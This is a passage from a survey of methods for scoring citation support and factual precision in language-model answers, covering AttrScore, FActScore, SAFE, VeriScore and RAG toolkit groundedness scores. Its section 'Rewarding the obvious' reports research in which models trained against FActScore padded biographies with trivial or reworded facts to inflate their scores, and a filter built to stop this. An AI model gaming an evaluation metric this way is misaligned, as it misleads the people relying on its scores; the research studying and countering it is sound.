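The researchers checked 50 random examples from the simulated set and found that 84% had the right label. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. Even so, bad labels alone can't explain why GPT-4 got nearly half of the simulated examples wrong.

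Another problem with the Bing test is that GPT-4 judged answers it had written, because New Bing ran on GPT-4. If GPT-4 misread a page when writing an answer, it might misread it in the same way when judging that answer. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result and warn against over-optimism. They recommend adding examples from other search engines but did not test any, so the size of the bias is unknown.

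### The released model in later evaluations

The Ohio State group released its training data and several trained judges. One of them, *attrscore flan t5 xl*, is Flan-T5 XL (the 3-billion-parameter size in the table above) fine-tuned on the combined data, according to its model card.

*OpenScholar* (2024), which describes a system that answers scientific questions from published papers, checks citations with this model and AttrScore's instructions. It then calculates recall and precision with ALCE's formulas, which take only yes-or-no judgments. Contradictory and insufficient citations therefore affect the score equally, even though the distinction between them is what sets AttrScore apart.

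*OpenScholar* also discards sentences of fewer than 50 characters, since many are headings. The second sentence of the Harrison answer, which gives the wrong age, has 49 characters. Unless a citation marker made it longer, the filter would remove it and the answer could get full marks.

AttrScore is not very independent of Google's entailment checkpoint, so it is a weak way to confirm that checkpoint's scores. Five of the six datasets used to train Google's checkpoint, all except PAWS, also contributed to AttrScore's training data.

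*SciAtlas* (2026) still uses OpenScholar's benchmark and scores each sentence's citations with an attribution model. Its score, too, depends on whether citations support a statement and has no separate penalty for contradiction.

### Retests of the three labels

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, tested the labels with newer language models as judges. They gave an attributable citation a score of 1 and a contradictory one 0. An extrapolatory citation scored 0 under their "strict" rule and 0.5 under their "relaxed" rule. They compared the results with human ratings of citation quality for 1,000 responses, on a five-point scale.

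With GPT-4o as the judge, scores correlated with human ratings of single statements at about 0.45 under either rule. For whole responses, the correlation fell to 0.22 under the strict rule and 0.13 under the relaxed one. AutoAIS recall had similar correlations, at 0.41 for statements and 0.22 for responses.

The annotators also considered whether citations were redundant and whether a more credible source was available. AttrScore ignores both by design, so these low figures don't show that GPT-4o was bad at judging support. The relaxed rule is also flawed. It gives extrapolatory sources half credit on the assumption that they are relevant but insufficient, but AttrScore also uses that label for irrelevant sources, so the passage about the Old English letter would earn half a point as evidence about Paul.

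Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, criticize the scheme for having no "partially supportive" label. One of their examples is the claim that Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, with a citation to a passage that lists him in the cast without naming his role. AttrScore would give this citation the same label as one about an unrelated actor.

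CAQA is a large test set built by editing facts from a knowledge graph (a database of linked facts) and turning them into citations. A 13-billion-parameter version of AttrScore, based on the Vicuna language model, was tested on CAQA and on 215 hand-labelled answers from ALCE. Its F1 for contradictions was 52.3 on CAQA but only 21 on the ALCE answers, compared with 37.7 for a similar model in the original Bing test. Its overall scores were 52.1 and 36, partly because it couldn't return the label for partial support.

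Training Vicuna on CAQA instead raised its overall score on CAQA to 93.3, but it scored only 38 on the hand-labelled answers. As RoBERTa had also shown in 2023, a model can learn how researchers generate errors without getting much better at finding the errors real systems make.

Some later work returned to two labels. AttributionBench, a 2024 collection by some of the same researchers, includes the Bing examples but merges both kinds of error into "not attributable". *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* describes AttrScore but uses human labels instead. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) still treats the three-way classification as an extension of earlier yes/no measures.

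### Finer labels in 2026

The choice of judge matters more when its verdicts also help train the model being judged. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) describe reinforcement learning in which a language-model judge supplies the reward. They argue that developers need to know how capable and biased the judge is before they trust the reward. If a judge accepted near misses like the Amazon salary, training would reward the system for producing them.

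*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports written by AI, separates contradiction from insufficient material and adds labels for partial support and missing citations. Its instructions to the judge also cover some cases that AttrScore leaves unclear. A source the software failed to retrieve doesn't count as contradicting a claim, and neither do figures that apply to different operating conditions. Several sources can jointly support a claim, so a biography and a music page could together establish Harrison's age.

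The judge gives one verdict on the original citation and another on the claim itself, for which it can use additional sources. A citation can therefore pass because the cited page supports the claim, even if the judge marks the claim as contradicted by a more accurate source.

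## FActScore and the checking of separate facts

FActScore measures the share of a text's atomic facts that a source supports, instead of giving the whole text a single verdict as AIS does. It doesn't need a label for partial support because each fact is small enough to be judged either supported or unsupported.

### A share instead of a verdict

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) object in *FActScore* that the all-or-nothing rule hides large differences. In their example, a source supports 66.7% of the facts in one biography and 10% in another, yet both would score zero. Judging sentence by sentence helps only a little, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. A "partial support" label would cover these mixed sentences, but Min and colleagues consider it subjective and expect raters to disagree.

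FActScore keeps the AIS principle that support depends on a particular source, but the source is different. AIS raters check the answer against the passage that came with it, whereas a FActScore evaluator picks one collection of texts, such as Wikipedia, and checks every system's output against it. A system can therefore score well without citing anything.

Let A be the list of atomic facts in a response y, and let C be the knowledge source. The score of one response is

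f(y) = (number of facts in A that C supports) / (number of facts in A)

The FActScore of a model is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it answers. Refusals don't count.

The Harrison answer contains three facts: his first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, it came out in November 1968, and he was 26 at the time. The source supports the first two, so the answer scores 2/3.

The formula rests on three assumptions:

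1. Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
2. Every fact matters equally.
3. The pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they satisfy these conditions fairly well. They don't recommend the metric for open-ended or debatable subjects.

FActScore also ignores recall, or how much of the relevant information a text covers. A model can raise its score by writing less or by refusing to discuss obscure people. One accurate biography of Mary I of England stops at her being declared illegitimate, without explaining how she regained her place in the succession. Min and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to report the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. In their automatic evaluation, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar scores, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography,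 compared with 37 for ChatGPT, and refused less often.

### Biographies of 183 people

For the human study, the researchers chose 183 people of various nationalities, from very famous to very obscure, from Wikidata, a public database. They requested a biography of each person from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine.

InstructGPT split each biography into facts, and human annotators corrected the result, splitting facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Other annotators then looked for each fact in Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant. They were freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test. The work cost about $4 per biography.

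The FActScores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. The published label shares show that irrelevant facts count against a system. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and it would have scored about 85% if irrelevant facts had been left out. But some facts are irrelevant only because of an earlier error. If a biography wrongly says that an actress appeared in a certain programme, the further fact that the programme is a TV show becomes irrelevant, so one mistake lowers the score twice.

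Two annotators labelled the same 10% of the data and agreed on 96% of facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. If both annotators assigned each label at its overall rate, Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.93, 0.82 and 0.73. These values compare well with the AIS raters' alpha of 0.69 to 0.79 on the support question, although a single short fact is easier to judge than a whole answer.

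About 70% of the disagreements concerned facts whose support is debatable, which violates the first assumption. Wikipedia's article on Gerhard Fischer has "inventor" in its title, but other text on the site credits an earlier metal detector to Alexander Graham Bell. The actor Chadwick Boseman produced one music video, so an annotator has to decide whether that makes him a producer. Another 21% of the disagreements came from annotation mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), which reviews the labels in several fact-checking benchmarks, separates debatable examples from mislabelled ones. Its reviewers call an example mislabelled only if they agree that the model's reasoning is correct and see nothing debatable.

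The human labels also measure support by Wikipedia, which isn't quite the same as truth. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for support for 30 facts about obscure people that ChatGPT had stated and Wikipedia didn't support. They found it for three, including the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere.

### Split, retrieve, judge

The automatic version replaces the annotators in three steps:

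1. **Split.** InstructGPT receives each sentence with several worked examples and breaks it into atomic facts.
2. **Retrieve.** A search model finds the five passages on the person's Wikipedia page that best match the fact. Each passage has at most 256 tokens.
3. **Judge.** A language model reads the passages and the fact, followed by "True or False?"

Min and colleagues tried ChatGPT and Inst-LLaMA as judges. Inst-LLaMA is a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. They combined some judges with a nonparametric check, in which a second model hides each token of the fact in turn and estimates how likely that token is, given text in the knowledge source. The combined method rejects a fact if the average likelihood is too low, even if the judge accepted it.

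This nonparametric check helped correct for Inst-LLaMA's biases. Inst-LLaMA labeled the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian "True", apparently because of his name, although a passage described him as a Canadian architect. The check rejected the claim.

Retrieval mattered even more. Without it, ChatGPT marked 90.1% of the facts in its own biographies as supported, while human annotators marked 58.3%. Even with retrieval, 70% of the 30 ChatGPT errors that the researchers inspected involved passages that neither confirmed nor contradicted the fact. For example, Wikipedia seldom states that an actor did *not* appear in a film, so the model would need to read the whole page to detect the omission.

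### A worse judge with a better average

On ChatGPT's biographies, the ChatGPT judge was better at judging individual facts, but the Inst-LLaMA combination came much closer to the human average. F1 here measures how well a judge finds unsupported facts, and a judge that called every fact unsupported would score 58.3.

| | ChatGPT with retrieval | Inst-LLaMA with retrieval and nonparametric check |
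|---|---|---|
| F1 on unsupported facts | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| Unsupported facts accepted, per 100 facts | about 11 | about 12 |
| Supported facts rejected, per 100 facts | about 4 | about 12 |
| Estimated FActScore | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| Difference from the human score | +6.8 points | +0.4 points |

The two middle rows don't appear in the paper but follow approximately from its F1 scores and averages. Inst-LLaMA misjudged about 24 facts in 100 and ChatGPT about 15, but Inst-LLaMA's errors fell evenly in both directions and nearly all cancelled out, while ChatGPT's were mostly in one direction.

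The balance doesn't hold for every system:

| Biographies by | Human annotators | ChatGPT judge | Inst-LLaMA combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 47.6% | 41.1% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 65.1% | 58.7% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 72.3% | 61.6% |

Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2%. To get it, an evaluator has to use the Inst-LLaMA combination for the first two systems and a different judge for PerplexityAI, and needs the human labels to know which judge to use. Both judges in the table rank the three systems correctly but understate PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT. The lead was 13.2 points in the human evaluation, 7.2 with the ChatGPT judge and 2.9 with the Inst-LLaMA combination.

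Min and colleagues suggest running both judges on a new system and reporting how well their scores correlate. This is a weak safeguard, because a high correlation doesn't show which judge's score is closer to the truth. Across 13 sets of biographies, 12 from models and one written by people, the correlation was 0.99, yet the judges scored GPT-4 at 73.1% and 59.9%.

### Open models as judges

The original software depended on commercial models that have since become outdated. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt it to run with open models and tested four of them on the original human labels. Google's Gemma came closest overall. It overestimated InstructGPT's score by 6.3 points and ChatGPT's by 1.7, and underestimated PerplexityAI's by 4.2. Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, was far too generous and overestimated the three by 24.6, 20.1 and 10.9 points. (The paper's commentary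 confuses some overestimates with underestimates, but the scores in its table are clear.)

Lage and Ostermann then used Olmo to split texts into separate facts and Gemma to judge them. On biographies by ten models, the results correlated at over 0.99 with both original estimators. These biographies have no human labels, so the correlation only shows agreement with other software. The scores themselves were much lower. GPT-4 scored 50.1%. InstructGPT scored 35.9%, whereas the two original estimators had given it 52.8% and 41.7%.

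The judging step alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because Gemma overestimated InstructGPT's accuracy on the human-labelled facts. The new set of people doesn't seem harder either, since InstructGPT scored slightly higher on it with both original estimators. The way Olmo splits text into facts may be responsible, but Lage and Ostermann tested that step only by comparing the wording of its facts with the human versions.

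### SAFE and the rechecked disagreements

Google DeepMind's SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) extends the method beyond biographies by searching Google instead of Wikipedia. It splits text with FActScore's prompt, rewrites vague references such as "he", and removes claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. A language model then searches for evidence on each remaining claim and rates whether the evidence supports it.

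DeepMind's researchers compared SAFE's verdicts with FActScore's human labels and found 72% agreement. They then checked a random sample of 100 disagreements, using the whole web, and judged SAFE to be right in 76.

The original annotators were told to go by Wikipedia, so they were right to reject a true fact that appeared only elsewhere. Some of SAFE's wins may therefore reflect the change of source rather than careless annotation. Rechecking only the disagreements also misses shared errors, as it did with TRUE's labels.

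Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, point out that SAFE was tested only on these biographies, although its developers used it on 38 topics. They also found that its relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and that 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these relevant claims gave the construction date of an Italian castle, in an answer to a question about what beautiful castles looked like inside.

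### VeriScore and claims that can be verified

Many long answers contain advice, opinions, jokes or personal stories, and splitting these into "facts" lowers a model's score for content that nobody could verify. Song and colleagues' alternative, VeriScore, extracts only claims about an event or state that evidence could confirm or refute. The claims keep details such as time and place when these are needed to identify what happened. The extractor processes one sentence at a time with the surrounding sentences as context, so it can replace "it" with, for example, an album's name without the separate step that SAFE needs.

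Three annotators compared the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts. They preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgments.

Some claims lose part of their meaning when split. For example, a text might say that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship *solidified* his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A judge can confirm the victory and the reputation separately without learning whether one strengthened the other. VeriScore keeps the claim whole, which makes it harder to verify. In two samples of 200, claims from answers to Reddit questions averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's biographical facts.

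VeriScore also tries to measure recall, with a formula from SAFE. If a response has n claims and the search results support S of them, then

precision P = S / n

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims a response needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it, for each type of question, to the median number of claims in the tested models' responses. K therefore depends on which models are tested, and adding one whose responses contain many claims can lower the other models' scores.

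For short factual questions, K was 4, so the Harrison answer, with two of its three claims supported, has a precision of 67%, a recall of 50% and a score of 57%. With the K of 26 used for biographies, it would score 14%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model, sets K to the median number of *supported* claims. That number is usually lower, so full recall is easier to reach, and the paper's scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

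To test the judging step, annotators rated 320 claims against up to ten Google results each. On 50 claims that all three annotators rated, they all agreed 82% of the time, with a chance-corrected kappa of 0.73. GPT-4o had the best overall F1 against their labels, 0.84, but its F1 on unsupported claims was only 0.73. A small open model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts also scored 0.84 overall. However, Song and colleagues used the same 320 claims to help choose which version of that model to keep, so its score may be slightly too high.

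"Unsupported" seldom meant false. The search results contradicted only 9 of the 320 claims and were inconclusive for 135. Song and colleagues looked further into 15 of these inconclusive claims. They confirmed one by reading a full web page and found weak evidence against another, but couldn't settle the rest. A low VeriScore can therefore mean that a model makes things up, or that a search engine's brief extracts can't settle its claims.

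### How the split changes the score

All these metrics count facts, so the score depends on how the software divides the text. (Several toolkits for retrieval-augmented generation split answers in a similar way.) FActScore's prompt includes examples in which each fact adds a little to the one before. In that style, the Harrison answer might become:

- George Harrison made a solo album.
- George Harrison's first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*.
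- *Wonderwall Music* came out in 1968.
- *Wonderwall Music* came out in November 1968.
- George Harrison was 26 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.

Four of the five have support, so the score rises from 67% to 80% without any change to the answer.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured this effect on biographies by 12 models. They kept the texts and the judge the same and varied the splitting method. The average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3%, and ChatGPT's from 36.8% to 52.2%.

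Most of that range comes from one poor method, which relied on a grammatical analysis of each sentence. It turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to state. The methods that prompted a language model directly gave averages between 33.0% and 35.3%, though some produced twice as many facts as others. The choice among sensible methods therefore matters less than the full range suggests, but it still moved ChatGPT's score by four points, enough to reverse a close comparison.

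Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each extracted fact against its original sentence and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. Otherwise, errors introduced by the splitter count against the evaluated model.

It is also unsettled whether splitting makes verification more accurate. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that earlier studies conflict, and proposes that splitting helps only when each part has its own matching evidence and a reliable label. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a splitter trained to suit the judge gave better overall results than prompted splitters. The paper also warns that splitting too finely may add noise.

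Facts can also lose their meaning when separated. FActScore's annotators had to read each fact in the context of its sentence. If a text said that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize while at the Sorbonne, they were to accept "Marie Curie was at the Sorbonne" only if she was there when she won. The automatic judge receives only the fact. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) illustrates the problem with a biography of Dick Hanley that mixes up an American football figure and a swimmer of the same name. Wikipedia supports each fact for one of the two men, so the biography scores 100% even though, as a whole, it matches neither.

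### Rewarding the obvious

A model can exploit the equal weighting of facts by repeating things that are almost certainly true. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to do this. One version of Mistral 7B wrote biographies full of trivial facts, and another restated easy facts in different words. The table gives both versions' scores before and after applying a filter designed to prevent this.

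| Metric | Normal biographies | Trivial facts | Repeated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| FActScore with filter | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| SAFE | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| SAFE with filter | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |

Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, reached a FActScore of 82.2% with trivial facts. The filter cut that to 0.68%.

The filter works between the splitting and judging steps. It uses an entailment model to find facts that follow from others, and never keeps both members of such a pair. For the five Harrison facts above, it could keep the release in November 1968 or the release in 1968, but not both. To choose, it gives each fact c a weight based on how surprising it is:

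weight(c) = −log P(c | H)

H is a set of statements that are true of almost anyone with a biography, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". A fact that H makes nearly certain has a weight close to zero. The filter picks the compatible set of facts with the greatest total weight and sends only those to the judge.

The filter has less effect on models that haven't been trained to raise their scores. *DnDScore* (2024) applied it to biographies that several methods had split into separate facts. Removing duplicates changed FActScore by at most two percentage points for every method but one, for which the score dropped by almost four. Repetition is therefore a bigger danger when developers train a model against the metric than when they only use it to evaluate one.

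The filter favours surprising facts, which aren't always the important ones. In a medical answer, the correct dose matters more than the year the drug went on sale. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) challenges FActScore's equal weighting for this reason and focuses on errors in the claims that matter most.

### Judges in 2026

Stronger models have replaced those used as judges in 2023, and some researchers have compared the newer judges with human annotators. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) compared labels from gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with those of two graduate students on 200 claims from the FActScore data. The model agreed with one student on 76.5% of claims and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. The paper concludes that the model performs on par with an individual human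 annotator.

That is a low standard. FActScore's original annotators agreed on 88% to 96% of facts, so the students' labels were probably less reliable. With only 200 claims, a difference of three or four points could also be due to chance.

In a larger audit in October 2026, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that VeriScore's "supported" labels are much more reliable than its "unsupported" ones. Two annotators judged claims without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. For verdicts based on Wikipedia, the figures were closer, at 76% and 78%.

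The ChatGPT judge of 2023 accepted too many claims, while VeriScore rejects too many. VeriScore's errors therefore won't cancel in an average, and a model's true precision is probably higher than VeriScore reports. The audit excludes claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are likely to be the difficult ones, so the confirmation rates may be somewhat too high.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) offers new human labels for testing such judges and differs from FActScore in several ways. Annotators read the full response before labelling a claim, rate the claim's importance as well as its factuality, and record the passage behind each verdict. If one annotator finds evidence that settles a claim and the other two find none, the label follows that evidence, whereas a majority vote would have discarded it. Two more people relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three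 sets of factuality labels agreed on 94% of them. Because these two worked from passages the original annotators had chosen, the figure measures agreement in reading the evidence but not in finding it.

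## Groundedness scores in retrieval-augmented generation toolkits

Many developers of retrieval-augmented systems measure support with a toolkit's ready-made "groundedness" or "faithfulness" score. Most toolkits calculate this score much as FActScore does, but use the passages the system retrieved for the question as the source. Unlike LaMDA's raters, the software doesn't search for authoritative sources.

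### RAGAS and TruLens

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced a toolkit for developers who have no reference answers to compare with. RAGAS calculates faithfulness in two steps. A language model first receives the question and the answer, and turns each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. It then receives the retrieved passages with the full list of statements, explains each one briefly, and decides "yes" or "no" on whether the passages support it. If S is the set of statements and V the set of supported ones, the score is

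F = |V| / |S|

The model is given the question when it splits the answer into statements, so it can expand "25 years old" into a full statement about Harrison, much like the explicature in AIS. But the published prompt has the model write statements from every sentence, so an offer of help can be counted as a statement and lower the score.

TruLens splits the answer into sentences by default and discards trivial ones such as "Hi". A language model then compares each remaining sentence with all the retrieved text, describes the evidence it finds, and gives a score from 0 to 3. TruLens rescales these scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them.

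The four-point scale makes the average harder to interpret. Three sentences average 0.67 whether each scores 2 or two score 3 and one scores 0. Every sentence may be slightly off in the first case, while a single sentence may be invented in the second.

Sentence splitting also leaves pronouns as they are, so the judge may match "it" to the wrong album, as ALCE's entailment model might.

TruLens gives the top groundedness score of 3 to an answer that admits not knowing, so a system that answered every question with "I don't know" would have perfect groundedness. Developers can use an alternative version of the score that marks down a refusal if the passages contain the answer. They can also check TruLens's separate answer relevance score, which is zero for refusals. In LaMDA's scheme, a refusal would lower only informativeness.

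### A single grade from Microsoft

Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators* describes two groundedness checks for the company's cloud customers. In the standard check, a language model chosen by the customer grades the response from 1 to 5, and a grade of 3 or more passes by default. The other, Groundedness Pro, uses Microsoft's model and returns "true" or "false" to indicate whether the response is strictly consistent with the context.

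Microsoft also has a groundedness evaluator in a library for .NET, its programming platform, and the full prompt is public in *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*. The judge model gives the whole response a single grade, without splitting it into parts or averaging scores. The meaning of each grade depends on whether the prompt also includes the user's question.

| Grade | Without the question | With the question |
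|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated to the context | Unrelated to the question or the context |
| 2 | Contradicts the context | On topic, but doesn't answer the question |
| 3 | Accurate, but with unsupported additions | Tries to answer, but includes incorrect information |
| 4 | Leaves out essential details | Correct but incomplete |
| 5 | Fully supported and complete | Fully correct and complete |

A contradiction can therefore score 2 when the evaluator isn't given the question and 3 when it is. In one of the prompt's examples, a festival starts on 5 June in the context but 5 July in the response, and the correct grade is 3. Microsoft doesn't document whether the cloud version uses this prompt. If it does, the festival answer would pass at the default threshold, so customers should test a few wrong answers before relying on that threshold.

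The .NET scale also combines support with completeness. In another example, the context lists a bookstore's 15% student discount, and the response mentions only that students get a discount. The response is graded 4 because it omits the figure, even though the context fully supports it. The cloud documentation instead describes groundedness as the precision side of quality, with a separate score for completeness.

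### RAGChecker and the reference answer

Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), most of them at Amazon, also calculate faithfulness in *RAGChecker* as the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. A language model extracts the claims and decides whether the passages entail each one. The researchers add a comparison with a correct reference answer, which sorts the claims into four groups.

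| | Reference answer supports the claim | Reference answer doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieved passages support the claim** | Correct and faithful | "Noise sensitivity" |
| **Retrieved passages don't support it** | "Self-knowledge" | "Hallucination" |

Faithfulness is the share of a system's claims that the retrieved passages support, including claims that the system copied from a mistaken page. Ru and colleagues tested eight systems on 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. The most faithful system combined Meta's Llama 3 70B with a neural search model. The passages supported 95.9% of its claims, but the reference answers supported only 60.6%. About 36% of its claims were supported by the passages but not by the reference answers.

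Some of those claims are probably true, because a reference answer can't include every relevant detail, but faithfulness can't separate the true ones from the false ones. GPT-4 with the same search model scored lower on faithfulness, at 92.9%, but the reference answers supported slightly more of its claims, 62.0%. Ru and colleagues conclude that the open models tended to rely on their passages indiscriminately.

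The extra groups require a reference answer for every question. Developers can prepare these answers for a test set but not for the questions users ask after release, when a score like RAGAS's is most convenient.

### A wrong page and a perfect score

Suppose a user asks what George Harrison's first solo album was and when it came out. The system retrieves a page that wrongly dates *Wonderwall Music* to November 1969, and answers:

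> George Harrison's first solo album was Wonderwall Music. It was released in November 1969.

The table compares this answer with the original Harrison answer, which used a correct page but gave his age as 26 instead of 25. It shows the scores each method should give if the judge makes no mistakes.

| Method | Correct page, wrong age | Wrong page, wrong year repeated |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS faithfulness | 0.67 | 1 |
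| TruLens groundedness | 0.5 or more, depending on the second sentence | 1 |
| Microsoft's .NET evaluator | 2 or 3 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |
| RAGChecker faithfulness | 67% | 100% |
| AIS | Not attributable | Attributable |
| LaMDA's groundedness rating | Not supported | Not supported |

The toolkits agree with AIS about the second answer because both check it against the source provided. A LaMDA rater would find the right date by searching. RAGChecker can also catch the error if the reference answer has the right year. One of the two claims would then count towards noise sensitivity, making it 50%.

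TruLens' *The RAG Triad* says that good scores show that an application is free of hallucination only "up to the limit of its knowledge base". That limit may not matter much when the knowledge base is a company's own manuals, which may be the best authority on its products, but it matters more when a system searches the open web.

RAGAS also counts supported claims, whereas LaMDA's groundedness metric counts supported answers. Suppose a system gives 100 answers with five claims each, and its sources fail to support 50 of the 500 claims. The average RAGAS score would be 90% however those 50 claims were distributed. LaMDA's groundedness would be 50% if they were in 50 different answers, but 90% if they were all in ten answers. The toolkit average is therefore a poor guide to how often users will receive an answer containing an unsupported claim.

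### Do the toolkits descend from Google's work?

None of the four tools has a documented link to AIS, LaMDA or TRUE. Es and colleagues don't cite any of the three, but they do cite FActScore as an example of checking answers against an external knowledge base, which they say isn't always possible.

Ru and colleagues don't cite the Google papers either. They trace RAGAS to TruLens, whose developers introduced the "RAG triad" of groundedness, context relevance and answer relevance in July 2023. RAGAS came out two months later with three very similar scores, so the connection is plausible, but Es and colleagues don't mention TruLens.

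The TruLens developers credit the triad to their own talk, course and documentation. TruLens' *Groundedness Evaluations* uses summaries from SummEval, one of TRUE's eleven datasets, but the developers took them directly from SummEval and kept its graded scores, such as 0.47, instead of using TRUE's yes/no labels.

Microsoft cites no source for its definition of groundedness in its cloud documentation or .NET code. Elsewhere, it calls its groundedness check a "RAG triad" evaluator, which is TruLens's phrase.

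The developers may still have known Google's papers, but the toolkits' scores share no procedure, model or human ratings with Google's metrics. Google's evidence about its own metrics therefore doesn't apply to these scores, and each toolkit's scores need to be checked separately against human ratings.

### RAGAS and the better of two answers

Es and colleagues tested RAGAS on WikiEval, a dataset they made from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it twice, once with the page's introduction and once without. Two annotators chose the more faithful answer in each pair. They agreed in about 95% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

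RAGAS scored the annotators' choice higher 95% of the time. With only 50 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 98%.

The pairs were also easy to tell apart. The events happened after ChatGPT's reported training cutoff, so it often had to guess without the page. In one pair, the faithful answer says that Christopher Nolan directed *Oppenheimer* and Cillian Murphy plays the title role, while the other answer names James Cameron and Tom Cruise.

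Choosing the better of two answers is easier than labelling one because the judge only has to give the better answer a higher score, which doesn't require a good cutoff. Both answers also respond to the same question and use the same page, so a difficult page affects both scores. ROC AUC doesn't require a cutoff either, but it compares answers to different questions, which is harder.

Splitting the answers into statements further reduces the effect of the judge's errors on the choice. Suppose one answer has three supported statements and the other has three unsupported ones, and the judge gets each statement wrong 20% of the time, independently. If it picks the answer with more accepted statements and breaks ties at random, it will choose the better answer about 94% of the time. A result like RAGAS's is therefore compatible with a judge that is wrong about one statement in five, which would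 be a serious problem for anyone using it to flag individual errors.

WikiEval provides better evidence that splitting answers helps. When Es and colleagues had ChatGPT score whole answers from 0 to 10, it agreed with the annotators on 72% of pairs. When they asked it to pick the more faithful answer, it agreed on only 54%, barely better than guessing. These results are a reason for caution about giving a whole response a single grade, as Microsoft's .NET evaluator does, although a 2023 result for ChatGPT may not hold for newer models.

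### TruLens on individual labels

The TruLens developers first published a very small check, on five summaries of the same news article. GPT-4's groundedness scores differed from the human scores by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.19 for GPT-3.5. They call this a "smoke test", a quick check that software basically works.

Snowflake's *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for the RAG Triad Metrics* (2025), also from TruLens's developers, is much more substantial. It tested GPT-4o as the judge on 11,000 examples from LLM-AggreFact, which combines human labels from eleven existing datasets. This task is harder than WikiEval's because the judge has to decide whether each claim has support. The paper also tested MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the task, and MLflow, another open-source toolkit.

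| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruLens groundedness | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| MiniCheck | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| MLflow faithfulness | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

At a precision of 0.78, more than a fifth of the claims TruLens accepted lacked support according to the human labels. Snowflake emphasizes that TruLens beat MiniCheck on precision, recall and F1, but MiniCheck was slightly ahead on kappa, so the two are about equally good in practice. Both kappas are well below the 0.70 for ALCE's recall check's agreement with its annotators, although that test used different texts.

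Snowflake also doesn't say which scores on TruLens's 0-to-3 scale it counted as "supported". Developers who want yes/no verdicts will have to choose a cutoff and test it themselves.

The results also depend on the prompt. Snowflake's *Eval-Guided Optimization of LLM Judges for the RAG Triad* reports that the team's previous prompt had a precision of only 0.62. The team improved it using automatic prompt-editing software and examples from RAGTruth, one of the eleven datasets, where the judge had been especially lenient. The added sentences include a warning to be careful about false positives and an instruction to consider indirect evidence. The number of unsupported claims the judge accepted fell from 2,504 to 1,088, while the number of supported claims it rejected rose only from 561 to 624.

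The examples used for editing were separate from the 11,000 test examples, but both came from LLM-AggreFact, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of text. The published accuracy may not hold for older versions of TruLens or for judges other than GPT-4o. Snowflake also found that language-model judges tend to be more lenient than people, as the ChatGPT judge was in the original FActScore study.

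### What the other tools have published

Microsoft reports no comparison with human raters in either the cloud documentation or the .NET source file. In the source file, the developers say only that they tested the prompt with GPT-4o and tuned it to work well with that model. They warn that results can be especially poor with smaller or local models.

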